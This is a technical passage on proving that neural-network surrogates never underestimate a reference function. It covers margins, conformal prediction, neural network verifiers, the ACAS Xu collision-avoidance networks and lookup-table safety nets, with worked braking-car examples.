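But a shift of 300 is very large for a network whose typical error is 3.3. The paper reports no smaller shifts for the aircraft function, and a shift of 30 might also have passed all 75,000 tests with about a tenth of the error. In that case the developer would be giving up most of the surrogate's accuracy to get the proof.

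Raising the targets by at least the margin in every box does not by itself guarantee that an ordinary network will overestimate, although the paper says it would. The network may fall short of the raised targets or dip between them, so it would also have to be monotone and pass the final check.

The guaranteed network compared more favorably in a smaller experiment on a one-input function with sudden jumps. Its error was only 0.23, while a plain network trained on targets raised by 0.5 had an error of 0.59 and still underestimated in 0.5% of 100,000 tests. A modest constant shift is not enough near a jump, and majoring points add the extra height only where the reference rises.

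The developer could also store the majoring points and use f_C as a lookup table. The table is also guaranteed never to underestimate, and it is always at least as close to the reference as the network is. In the one-input experiment, the table's error was 0.10. For the aircraft function, the network saves memory by storing 17,088 numbers instead of 150,000. But at 32 bits each, 150,000 numbers take up only 0.6 MB, far below the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues considered suitable for older aircraft computers. If size were the only concern, the table would be the better choice here, because it fits easily and is at least as accurate.

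The network becomes more useful as the grid gets finer. Halving the width of the boxes in all six inputs would reduce the average margin to about 130 and require 9.6 million points. If each run of the reference takes a second, one processor would need 111 days to compute them. Halving the width again would bring the table to about 2.5 GB, while the network could stay small if it still fitted the points well. No practical grid could reduce the margin to the plain network's error of 3.3, because the boxes would have to be about 80 times narrower than the original ones in every input, which would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ points.

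### Other ways to choose a margin

Engineers can also train an ordinary network and then raise all its outputs. The size of the shift, and what it guarantees, depend on what they know.

| Method | What engineers must know | What they can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Majoring points | The reference is non-decreasing | No underestimate in the domain |
| Shift from rates of change | How fast the reference and the network can change | No underestimate in the domain |
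| High-probability shift | Calibration inputs come from the same source as those in use | A limit on the rate of underestimation, with stated confidence |
| Standard conformal prediction | Calibration inputs come from the same source as those in use | A limit on the average rate over many calibration sets |

### Shifts from rates of change

Suppose that the reference changes by at most L_f for each unit of change in its input, and the network by at most L_g. If every x in the domain lies within a distance δ of some tested point c, then

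f(x) − g(x) ≤ f(c) − g(c) + (L_f + L_g)·δ.

The engineers find the worst shortfall at the tested points, add (L_f + L_g)·δ to it, and raise the network's output by the total. Neither function has to be monotone.

For the braking car, f rises by at most 6 m for each extra metre per second, and the hand-made network's output rises by at most 5 m. If the engineers test every whole number of metres per second, no speed is more than 0.5 m/s from a tested one. The network never underestimates f at the tested speeds, so the shift is (6 + 5) × 0.5 = 5.5 m, close to the 5 m needed with majoring points.

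This is pessimistic because the two functions rise together. Their difference changes by at most 1 m for each metre per second, which reduces the shift to 0.5 m. The same limit rules out large errors in narrow bands. Between two exact answers 0.3 m/s apart, the underestimate can be at most 0.15 m.

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) compares the two functions more closely. In each box, it replaces the reference with a tangent and calculates how far the reference can curve away from that tangent. For the braking car and a box 1 m/s wide, a tangent at the middle is at most 2.5 cm below f. If the engineers knew only that f rises by at most 6 m for each extra 1 m/s, they would have to allow for a difference of 3 m. A verification program then compares the network with the tangent and splits the box if the result is inconclusive.

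If verification proves that the network is always within ε of the reference, adding ε to the network's output gives an estimate that is never below the reference and at most 2ε above it. On a desktop computer, Mathiesen and colleagues took 95 seconds to verify a small seven-input network that imitates a spacecraft's motion. A harder case had only three inputs, but its reference was a network with 4.2 million parameters. Checking a 67,000-parameter replacement took 89 hours and required 3.5 million boxes.

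They also found large errors in a network whose mean squared error was only 0.002, equivalent to a typical error of about 0.04. The verification program found two starting points near a corner of the domain from which the network's predictions were off by more than the permitted 0.1. It confirmed that the network met this limit on 99.03% of the domain. A developer could restrict the network to that part or accept a larger ε.

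The weak point of this approach is that it needs L_f, the limit on the reference's slope. Engineers can calculate L_f if the reference has a convenient formula, but a slow industrial simulation may not have one. If they estimate L_f from the steepest slope between samples, they may miss a steeper stretch, and the guarantee is lost. A reference with a jump has no finite L_f, although majoring points can handle jumps.

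### Shifts that are safe with high probability

Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta raise the network's output by its largest underestimate on a calibration set. Their method needs no assumption about the shape of the network or the function it approximates. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* bounds the probability of an underestimate using Bernstein's inequality. This inequality limits how much an observed proportion is likely to differ from the true probability.

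The braking network whose outputs an engineer lowered by 1.67 m to make its errors average zero underestimates most at 0, 10, 20 and 30 m/s. With 1,000 random calibration speeds, the closest one to any of these is typically about 0.005 m/s away, where the network is 1.662 m too low. If its outputs are raised by 1.662 m, the network still underestimates at roughly one speed in 1,000, but by no more than 5 mm.

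The remaining errors are so small because both functions change gradually. The probability bound does not account for this, so by itself it would also allow a rare underestimate of 10 m. An engineer who needs to know the worst error also needs a limit on how fast both functions change.

The worst calibration error sets the shift, so a few large errors make a network very conservative. The researchers therefore add an estimate of the shift to the training loss. In Ducoffe's braking-distance results, this loss led to the mean squared error of 94 mentioned earlier, compared with 112 for an asymmetric squared error. With the new loss and the shift, the root mean square error was about four times that of ordinary training, compared with a 94-fold increase for the aircraft network with majoring points. The experiments used different data, so comparing these increases gives only a rough idea of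 how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof at every point.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a general way to turn past errors into a margin for new predictions. For a surrogate that must not underestimate, the engineers calculate the shortfall f(x) − g(x) on n calibration inputs that they kept out of training. They sort the shortfalls and raise the network by the k-th smallest, where

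k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and α is the rate of underestimation they are prepared to accept. The brackets mean rounding up. With 999 inputs and α = 0.001, k is 999, so the shift is the largest shortfall.

If the calibration inputs and the new input come from the same source, the raised network underestimates with probability at most α. *On some practical challenges of conformal prediction* (2025) shows that one-sided conformal limits can reproduce the traditional limits based on sorted samples, which predate the name "conformal prediction".

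The standard method uses the size of each error and ignores its direction, so its margin can be larger than necessary. If a network overestimates by up to 10 m but never underestimates by more than 1 m, the margin could approach 10 m even though 1 m would be enough. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives a one-sided version for lower bounds, and *Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) treats errors above and below the prediction separately. The second paper builds on a method that adjusts the margin as conditions change. This adjustment would be difficult for a surrogate because it requires true answers during operation, and the reference that provides them does not run on board.

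The standard promise is also an average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn, and they have only one. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) calculate that with 100 calibration points and a promise that 90% of predictions will be safe, about 46% of predictors fall below 90%, and about 10% fall below 86%. They propose choosing k so that a single predictor reaches the promised rate with a stated confidence. For 95% confidence in this example, the engineers would use the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st.

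The same formula gives a tighter bound for braking distance without changing the network or the shift. When the shift is the largest of n shortfalls, the chance that the true rate of underestimation exceeds ε is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With Ducoffe's 181,000 calibration cases and the same one-in-a-billion chance that the bound fails, ε is about 1.1 in 10,000, compared with the reported 4 in 10,000.

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues also warn that a guarantee for the whole domain may fail in part of it. Engineers can calibrate each region separately, but each region then has fewer points. Knowing that the reference is monotone removes the problem only if engineers also check the network at the corners of boxes. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026), for example, combines monotone networks with conformal margins in a surrogate for material behaviour,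 but its margins are still statistical.

Conformal prediction needs about 10 million calibration runs of the reference to guarantee an average failure rate of one in 10 million. Nearly the same number of runs would be enough to halve the width of the aircraft surrogate's boxes in all six inputs. The surrogate would then have no underestimates anywhere in the domain, but its average margin of about 130 might be much larger than the conformal shift.

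## How can a trained network be checked over a whole input domain?

A network trained in the ordinary way has both positive and negative weights, so its output isn't guaranteed to rise with speed. Engineers can still use a program called a verifier to look for a proof after training. The verifier takes the finished network, a set of inputs D and a property that should hold for every input in D, such as g(x) ≥ f(x). It tries to prove the property or find a counterexample, which here is an input where the network's answer is too low. If it does neither in the time allowed, the property remains undecided.

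Most verifiers calculate outer bounds on the output, a range that is certain to contain every value the network can produce on D. If the worst end of that range satisfies the property, so does every output. If the range is too wide to show whether the property holds, the verifier splits D into smaller sets and repeats the calculation on each.

### A check by hand with intervals

Here is a coarser surrogate for the braking car, whose stopping distance is f(v) = v²/10:

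g(v) = 1.5·max(0, v) + 3·max(0, v − 15).

The network's output equals f at 0, 15 and 30 m/s and overestimates it by up to 5.6 m in between. The simplest way to check this by machine is to pass a range of speeds through the network instead of a single speed. In the cell from 20 to 20.1 m/s, the first neuron gives between 20 and 20.1 and the second between 5 and 5.1, so the output is between 45 and 45.45 m. The longest stopping distance in this cell is 40.4 m, so the network is safe throughout the cell.

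The check fails on the cell from 14.9 to 15 m/s, where the lowest output is 22.35 m, at 14.9 m/s, and the longest stopping distance is 22.5 m, at 15 m/s. The network is safe, but the check cannot confirm this because it compares values at two different speeds. If an engineer divides the domain into 300 cells of 0.1 m/s, 290 pass and ten fail, all near 0, 15 or 30 m/s. Ten still fail with 3,000 cells, because g and f touch at those three speeds and leave no room for slack in the bounds.

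The engineer then adds 0.5 m to every output and tests each cell by comparing g at its lower end, plus 0.5 m, with f at its upper end. The margin is smallest in the last cell, from 29.9 to 30 m/s, where the lowest output is 90.05 m and the car needs at most 90 m. All 300 cells pass, which proves that the raised network never underestimates from 0 to 30 m/s.

A smaller margin needs more cells. In the last cell, the output can be 4.5 m lower than at 30 m/s for each metre per second of cell width. A margin of 0.5 m therefore needs at least 270 equal cells, 5 cm needs 2,700, and 5 mm needs 27,000. With no margin, the check fails however many cells are used. A very tight surrogate therefore takes more computing time, and half a metre is small compared with the network's existing overestimate, which exceeds 5 m at some speeds.

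Dividing the range into equal cells is also wasteful. If the verifier starts with the whole range and keeps halving only the cells that fail, it needs 42 cells for the 0.5 m margin. The widest cell spans 3.75 m/s, and the narrowest, which lie just below 30 m/s, span about 0.06 m/s each.

Gauffriau and colleagues make the same comparison at their majoring points, but they rely on the network never decreasing. For a network with negative weights, the interval calculation supplies a lower bound instead, but the bound can be very loose. For example, max(0, v) − max(0, v − 1) equals 1 at every speed v from 10 to 20 m/s. Interval arithmetic subtracts a number between 9 and 19 from a number between 10 and 20, which gives a range from −9 to 11. The range is too wide because the calculation treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same speed.

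### Sound and complete

The interval check is sound, meaning that any property it declares true is true. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always correctly determines whether a property is true or false. The interval check is not complete, because it can never settle the ten cells where g and f touch.

Unsound methods can give many wrong answers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual contest between verifiers. One entrant, SobolBox, estimates a network's output range from well-spread sample points, and its developer describes its positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox reported 795 of 1,080 properties of small sentence-classifying networks as true. The winning tool proved 433 of the 1,080 and found counterexamples to the other 647, so at least 362 of SobolBox's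 positive answers were wrong.

### Linear bounds

A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input, using straight lines. Suppose the input z of a neuron max(0, z) can lie anywhere from l, which is negative, to u, which is positive. The neuron's output then never rises above the line

u(z − l)/(u − l),

and never falls below the line αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1.

In the braking surrogate, the second neuron has z = v − 15, which runs from −15 to 15 over the whole domain. With α = ½, the network's output is at least

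1.5v + 1.5(v − 15) = 3v − 22.5.

The reference curves upwards, so it lies on or below the straight line 3v that joins its values at 0 and 30 m/s. Without any splitting, the verifier has shown that the network underestimates by no more than 22.5 m. Interval arithmetic over the whole domain gives a limit of 90 m. Both limits are correct but very loose, because the network never underestimates.

The limit depends on the slope α and rises to 45 m when α is 0 or 1. α,β-CROWN, which won the contest in 2025 and 2026, automatically adjusts these slopes to make the bounds as tight as possible.

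### Exact solvers and branch and bound

Once the sign of a neuron's input is known, max(0, z) is either 0 or z, and the line is exact, so an exact solver considers both cases for each undecided neuron. The braking surrogate has only one undecided neuron, which switches on at 15 m/s. Below that speed g(v) = 1.5v, and above it g(v) = 4.5v − 45. These lines join the values of f at 0, 15 and 30 m/s, and f lies on or below them. Checking the two cases therefore proves g ≥ f with no margin, which 3,000 interval cells could not do.

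The number of cases can double with each neuron, so 300 neurons can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Branch and bound avoids checking most cases. The verifier first calculates linear bounds, splits a neuron or an input range only where the bounds are inconclusive, and drops a branch as soon as its bounds prove the property. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ones.

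| Method | Sound? | Complete? | Result for the braking surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample points | No | No | Finds no underestimate but proves nothing |
| Intervals, no splitting | Yes | No | Underestimates by at most 90 m |
| Linear bounds, no splitting | Yes | No | Underestimates by at most 22.5 m |
| Intervals, splitting the speeds | Yes | No | Proves g + 0.5 ≥ f in 42 cells, but never g ≥ f |
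| Exact solver, or linear bounds splitting the neurons | Yes | Yes, for linear properties of networks built from max(0, ·) | Proves g ≥ f in two cases |

The word "sound" in this table assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding inside the verifier can undermine it.

### Bounding the reference

The interval check used the largest value of f in each cell, which was easy to find because the formula v²/10 rises with speed. If f comes from a simulation instead, the engineers still need an upper bound over the entire cell. As in the previous section, they can get one from a single run if they know that the simulation's output never decreases as speed rises, or how steeply it can change.

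Otherwise, they have to carry ranges through the simulation's equations. For example, if the car's deceleration can be anything from 4.8 to 5.2 m/s², the longest stopping distance from speeds between 29.9 and 30 m/s is 30²/9.6 = 93.75 m. This is harder for a simulation that advances in small time steps, because the excess width added to the range at each step compounds. If every step made the range 0.1% wider than necessary, it would be 2.7 times as wide as necessary after 1,000 steps. A verifier may therefore fail because of the simulation even if it can handle the network easily.

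The property must also be in a form that the verifier accepts. Most exact solvers require linear inequalities, so an engineer would replace v²/10 with straight lines on or above it. Until recently, the contest's file format also could not relate the output directly to the input, as g(x) ≥ f(x) does. The LinearizeNN benchmark avoids this limit by adding connections that carry the inputs through to the last layer. Its networks steer a taxiing aircraft, and the task is to show that the output stays within a band around a simpler linear model. This is close to the property that a surrogate needs. The networks have 203,000 parameters and four inputs, and in 2025 several tools solved all 60 problems.

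### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the best-known test case for verifiers. Its designers compute a score for each piece of advice in each situation by modelling the encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the next situation depends partly on the advice and partly on chance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) puts the raw table of scores at hundreds of gigabytes. Even the thinned-out table is too large for the latest versions of one flight management computer, which have 512 MB of memory.

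In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with a faster version of Julian and colleagues' compressed table, made up of 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, and covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height. It takes five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and outputs five scores, the lowest of which marks the best advice.

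Developers had already tested earlier collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered such testing insufficient for a network.

### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily lets neurons' outputs differ from max(0, z), then repairs the mismatches one at a time. It splits a neuron into two cases only after that neuron has needed five repairs. Splitting about a tenth of the neurons was often enough.

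Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on many of the networks.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 undecided |
| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated |
| 3 and 4. If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | All proved |
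| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in a particular region | 1 each | All proved |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Undecided |
| 8. With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

The completed checks took about ten days of computing. Reluplex was a big advance at the time. It settled each of eight much simpler properties in under two minutes, while two general-purpose solvers could not settle any of them within four hours each.

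The violations were as informative as the proofs. For property 8, Reluplex found an input where the network disagreed with the table, confirming a fault also seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, Katz and colleagues decided that the expectation was wrong and the networks were acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. Reluplex could not detect the mistake in property 2 itself, because a verifier checks only the properties engineers specify.

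Proof time also depended on the size of the input set. One test checked whether the advice could change if every input moved slightly away from a chosen point. For one point, the proof took six seconds when the inputs could move by 0.01 and four hours when they could move by 0.1.

### How far the tools have come

The 2026 contest gave verifiers 186 ACAS Xu problems, with properties 1 to 4 applied to all 45 networks and the other properties to one network each. The time limit was 116 seconds per problem, so the whole set takes at most six hours on a rented machine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools solved every problem, including those Reluplex had failed to solve. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in 47.

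Splitting accounts for much of this success. A deliberately simple entrant, which searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without splitting, solved only 92 of the 186. Better bounds also help. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses curved constraints instead of straight lines and obtains narrower output ranges on these networks than three established tools. But those tools are fast, taking 0.16 to 5.9 seconds per network on average.

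Other networks in the contest are much larger or have many more inputs.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Set of inputs | Solved by the best tool in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The whole range of states | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Chosen regions | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | Mostly small changes around one example | 62 of 62 |
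| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Tiny changes to one image | 160 of 200 |

The best tool solved 38 of 60 problems in a harder image set, which the organisers chose partly because α,β-CROWN had failed on some of them. These problems cover only tiny changes to single images, so a proof over every image a camera might produce is far beyond current tools. A braking surrogate with six inputs and 50,000 parameters is much closer to the networks that verifiers handle well. Success on ACAS Xu does not guarantee that verifiers will succeed on the surrogate, though, because they must prove that it stays close to a reference at every point, while the ACAS Xu properties only require certain scores to stay in order or below a limit.

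Verifiers also make mistakes. In the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 entrants, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers judged incorrect. Most of these answers came from an unfinished tool that produced invalid counterexamples because of a late bug. An invalid counterexample wastes time, but a false proof could certify an unsafe network. To catch false proofs, the organisers include problems with known answers and problems with well-hidden counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect answers in the main part of the contest, although its developers had the AI tool Claude Code write it in two months.

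Engineers may also want to check properties that depend on how inputs relate to one another. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* gives the example of a slower aircraft approaching from behind, where the advice should be "clear of conflict". A box with a separate range for each input cannot express the condition that one speed is no greater than the other. The paper checks this property on a compressed table and notes that network verification usually relies on such boxes. A new version of the contest's file format, released in 2026, can express linear relations between inputs and describe two networks or two runs of the same network. With two runs, an engineer could check that a trained network never gives a shorter braking distance at a higher speed, and then apply the majoring-points method even if the network was not built to be monotone.

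### An unintended behaviour

Verifiers can also find faults in networks that have no reference function. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a study by Cofer, Liu and Osipychev of a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. Using Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, they confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. But they also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance, which is the more urgent situation.

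Cofer calls this an unintended behaviour, meaning something the network does that nobody specified or wanted. The study found it because somebody thought to check oncoming aircraft at close range. If there had been a reference function, checking the single property that the network agrees with it everywhere would have covered this case and all the others.

### The ForMuLA project

EASA and Collins Aerospace examined these methods in a joint project, Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), which published its report in April 2023. According to Cofer, who works at Collins, the project proposed formal methods as an anticipated means of compliance for several of EASA's objectives. The project demonstrated the methods on networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft part from a series of sensor readings.

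The project checked stability, robustness and monotonicity, and studied how well the methods cope with larger networks. Collins also contributed three such networks to the contest, with properties of three types:

- **Robustness:** the estimate changes little when between 2 and 16 of the readings change by 5% to 40%.
- **Monotonicity:** the estimate moves in the expected direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%.
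- **If-then:** the estimate stays within an expected range when the inputs stay within given ranges.

In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17. Each robustness or monotonicity property covers inputs near one example, and the robustness properties vary at most 16 of at least 400 inputs. These results therefore fit EASA's view in 2024 that formal methods were limited to local evaluations. They do not show that a network never makes the dangerous error of overestimating a part's remaining life.

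Cofer is more optimistic than EASA about networks with a few numerical inputs. He suggests that such networks could support functions up to DAL A, the most critical level, if developers follow a full learning assurance process and justify the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour. They could do this with formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. The ACAS Xu results support his argument that small networks are tractable, but most of the ten properties cover only parts of the input domain.

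### The network, the reference and the loop

A network could satisfy all ten ACAS Xu properties and still differ from the table in situations the properties don't cover. Proving that the network matches the table everywhere would rule this out. Christensen and colleagues conclude from earlier work that formal tools give strong guarantees for selected properties, but that researchers have not used them to show full agreement across the table. They address this by storing the network's errors in a smaller table.

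Agreement with the reference table does not guarantee safety either, because the table may give bad advice. A network that recommends a weak turn where the table recommends a strong one may still keep the aircraft apart. Safety depends on how the aircraft moves when it follows the advice. Each turn changes the distances and angles that the network receives next, so engineers have to analyse the network and the aircraft together, as a closed loop.

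The braking car shows how a loop can fail even though the proof about the network is correct. Suppose the car travels at 30 m/s and checks for obstacles every 0.1 s. It brakes when the distance to an obstacle is no more than the raised network's output, 90.5 m. At one check the obstacle is 92 m away, so the car does not brake. By the next check the car has covered 3 m and the obstacle is 89 m away, but the car needs 90 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 11 km/h. The network never underestimated the braking distance. The engineers had left out the distance covered between checks, and adding 0.1·v to the braking threshold would fix the problem.

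To prove that a loop is safe, a verifier can start from a set of possible situations, calculate bounds on the advice, use them to bound where both vehicles can be one step later, and repeat. The bounds tend to widen with each step. Another approach is to find a set of safe situations that the vehicle can never leave. The safety certificates in the contest use this second approach. Their designers combine the controller, the vehicle's motion and the safety limits into a single network, so an ordinary verifier can check the whole range of states at once. Three tools solved all 12 problems in 2026, proving six certificates and refuting six, but the systems had at most six state variables.

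For collision avoidance, Katz and colleagues left verification of the closed loop to future work. Christensen and colleagues report that other researchers have since proved that simplified, open-source versions of the ACAS systems avoid collisions. The simplifications are considerable, since the horizontal version fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second (about 220 km/h). Christensen and colleagues also cite a later comparison of verification methods for this task, which found none that was both complete and able to handle large problems.

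## Can a lookup table correct a network's remaining errors?

Verification often leaves engineers with a network that is right almost everywhere and a list of regions where it is wrong or the proof failed. They can keep the network and store the reference's own answers for those regions, rather than retrain the network and risk new errors elsewhere. Researchers call this hybrid design a safety net and have developed it mainly for collision avoidance, where the reference is already a table.

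### How the hybrid works

The engineers divide the domain into regions and compare the network with the table in each one. If a region fails the comparison, or the verifier cannot determine whether it passes, they store the table's answers for that region. In flight, the computer uses the table's stored answer if the current situation falls in one of these regions, and otherwise runs the network.

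The hybrid agrees with the table on every input. If the input's region is in the store, the answer comes from the table. Otherwise, the engineers have already shown that the network gives the table's answer there. This guarantee requires that the regions cover the whole domain and that the comparison is sound, but it does not depend on the network's accuracy. If the network were wrong everywhere, the store would hold the entire table. Errors and unfinished proofs therefore increase memory use but do not make the advice wrong.

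### Checking whole boxes

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues introduced the design for ACAS Xu in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). They trained several sets of 45 networks and selected two. They trained and tested on the whole table, since the networks only had to copy it.

The smaller networks agreed with the table on 95.4% of its entries and the larger ones on 95.8%. Many of those entries are easy to match, because beyond 10,000 ft the table's advice is "clear of conflict" 95% of the time. Below 500 ft, agreement fell to 71.5% for the smaller networks and 75.6% for the larger ones.

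To locate the errors, the researchers fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 ft/s and assumed no vertical separation. The table's grid divided the remaining three inputs, the distance and two angles, into 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly, a verifier that uses linear bounds, settled 78% to 79% of the boxes in about 15 minutes. The researchers then ran two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, on the rest for 48 hours for the smaller networks and 56 hours for the larger. 6,912 boxes failed for the smaller networks and 1,664 for the larger.

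Damour and colleagues report sizes of 122 MB for the smaller networks and 218 MB for the larger ones, and only 162 kB and 39 kB for the stored boxes. The network sizes look about 45 times too large. The smaller networks have 713,475 parameters in total, which take up 2.9 MB at four bytes each, so Damour and colleagues seem to have multiplied by the number of networks, 45, twice. The 45 networks that Katz and colleagues checked are only slightly smaller and take up less than 3 MB. The sizes for the stored boxes are too low because they include the limits of each box but not the table's scores. Adding the scores could bring the total for the smaller networks' boxes to about 0.7 MB, which is still small.

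If the speeds could vary, the lookup table would grow, because there would be 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. If the same share of boxes failed, the limits and scores could take up to 300 MB for the smaller networks and 72 MB for the larger ones, so the larger networks would need less memory overall. At the same rate, checking the smaller networks would take one computer eight months. The researchers justify fixing the speeds by saying that these are usually the worst case and that the advice is similar for slower aircraft. That is a reasonable start, but it does not prove agreement at other speeds.

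### What counts as agreement inside a box

Damour and colleagues say that their system's outputs are guaranteed to match the table's exactly. This is true in the 87% of boxes where the table gives the same advice at every corner, because the network must give that advice throughout the box. In the other 13%, the check accepts the advice from any corner at every point in the box, so a network could pass with "strong right" near a corner where the table has "strong left", if another corner has "strong right".

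The original system does not simply take the advice from a corner. It interpolates the scores between grid points and then picks the best. Here is an invented example with two neighbouring grid points, where the lowest score wins:

| Advice | Score at first point | Score halfway | Score at second point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Strong right | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Clear of conflict | 4 | 4 | 4 |

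Halfway between the points, "clear of conflict" has the best interpolated score, although it doesn't have the best score at either point. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the same effect in the version for airliners. At the halfway point, the check on corners would reject a network that gave "clear of conflict" and accept one that gave "strong left". To prove agreement in such boxes, a verifier would have to compare the network with the interpolated scores. The other boxes don't have this problem, because advice that has the best score at every corner also has the best interpolated score everywhere between them.

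### Checking every grid point

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, used a simpler check that needs no verifier. They ran their networks at every grid point of two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for horizontal advice and VCAS for vertical advice, and stored every point where a network was wrong.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
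| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

They trained these networks to predict only the best advice instead of all the scores, which shrank the store at least tenfold for smaller networks in their tests on VCAS. Damour and colleagues had earlier found that predicting only the advice worked worse for a network of a different shape. It agreed with the table on 76.1% of entries when trained this way, compared with 96.3% when trained to predict the scores.

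Jeannin and colleagues explain that ACAS X sometimes adjusts the table's scores in flight, for example when the aircraft is near the ground or has to coordinate with another equipped aircraft. A hybrid that returns only the winning advice has no scores to adjust, so a full system would need another way to handle these cases.

### The effect of rounding

In flight, the new hybrid rounds each situation to the nearest grid point before consulting the lookup table. Only a finite number of inputs can therefore reach the network, and Christensen and colleagues have checked them all, so their claim of 100% correctness is true of everything after the rounding step. The rounding itself can still change the advice, because the original system interpolates between grid points.

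Suppose a table holds the braking car's stopping distances at 10, 20 and 30 m/s, which are 10, 40 and 90 m. At 24 m/s the car needs 57.6 m. Interpolation gives 60 m, which is safe, but rounding to 20 m/s gives 40 m, which is 17.6 m too short. A hybrid could make this error even if it matched the table at every grid point.

In HCAS, the grid points for the other aircraft's direction are 9° apart, so rounding can shift the direction by up to 4.5°. At 10,000 ft, a 4.5° shift moves the other aircraft's apparent position by 785 ft. Jeannin and colleagues define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. A shift this large does not necessarily make the advice unsafe, but it needs its own analysis. In *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks*, MathWorks warns that the wrong interpolation scheme can result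 in collisions.

Christensen and colleagues describe the rounding as a deliberate departure from the original system and leave a guarantee for inputs between grid points to future work. A finer grid would reduce the rounding error, but halving the spacing in all three HCAS inputs would require checking about eight times as many points.

### Does the network save memory?

Christensen and colleagues compare their hybrids with a full table-based system, which needs 4 GiB or more, and report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS. Much of that reduction comes from HCAS being a smaller problem, with only 2.15 million grid points. The hybrid returns one of five pieces of advice at each point, so a plain list with one byte per point would give exactly the same answers without a network. That list would take 2.05 MiB, less than half the size of the hybrid. For VCAS, an equivalent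 list would take 34.8 MiB, against 223 MiB for the hybrid.

The VCAS store is so large partly because its format uses about 280 bytes for each wrong point. The researchers estimate that a compact format would reduce the total to about 20 MiB. That would be smaller than the one-byte list, but packing two pieces of advice into each byte would shrink the list to 17.4 MiB.

A network might save more memory on the full systems, whose tables are much larger, but the size of a full-scale hybrid is still unknown. HCAS assumes both aircraft fly at 200 ft/s, while the real standard covers speeds up to 600 knots (about 1,000 ft/s). VCAS limits climbs and descents to 6,000 ft per minute, against 10,000 in the standard. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion points for each network instead of 53,792. If 40 networks were still wrong at 0.35% of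 the points, the store would need about 170 million entries. Even at 13 bytes each, these would take up 2.2 GB, more than four times the memory of the flight computer the researchers use for comparison. Better networks or a better way of dividing the problem could reduce this, but the full system's richer advice would also be harder to learn.

Speed is less of a concern, because the system needs only one answer per second and both hybrids took under 50 microseconds per answer on average on a workstation processor. The researchers have not reported timings on an aircraft computer.

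### Evidence for the authorities

Christensen and colleagues match their design to 11 of EASA's objectives. The best match is LM-10, under which the applicant must verify the trained model against its requirements. If the requirement is to give the table's advice at every grid point, the engineers have tested it completely.

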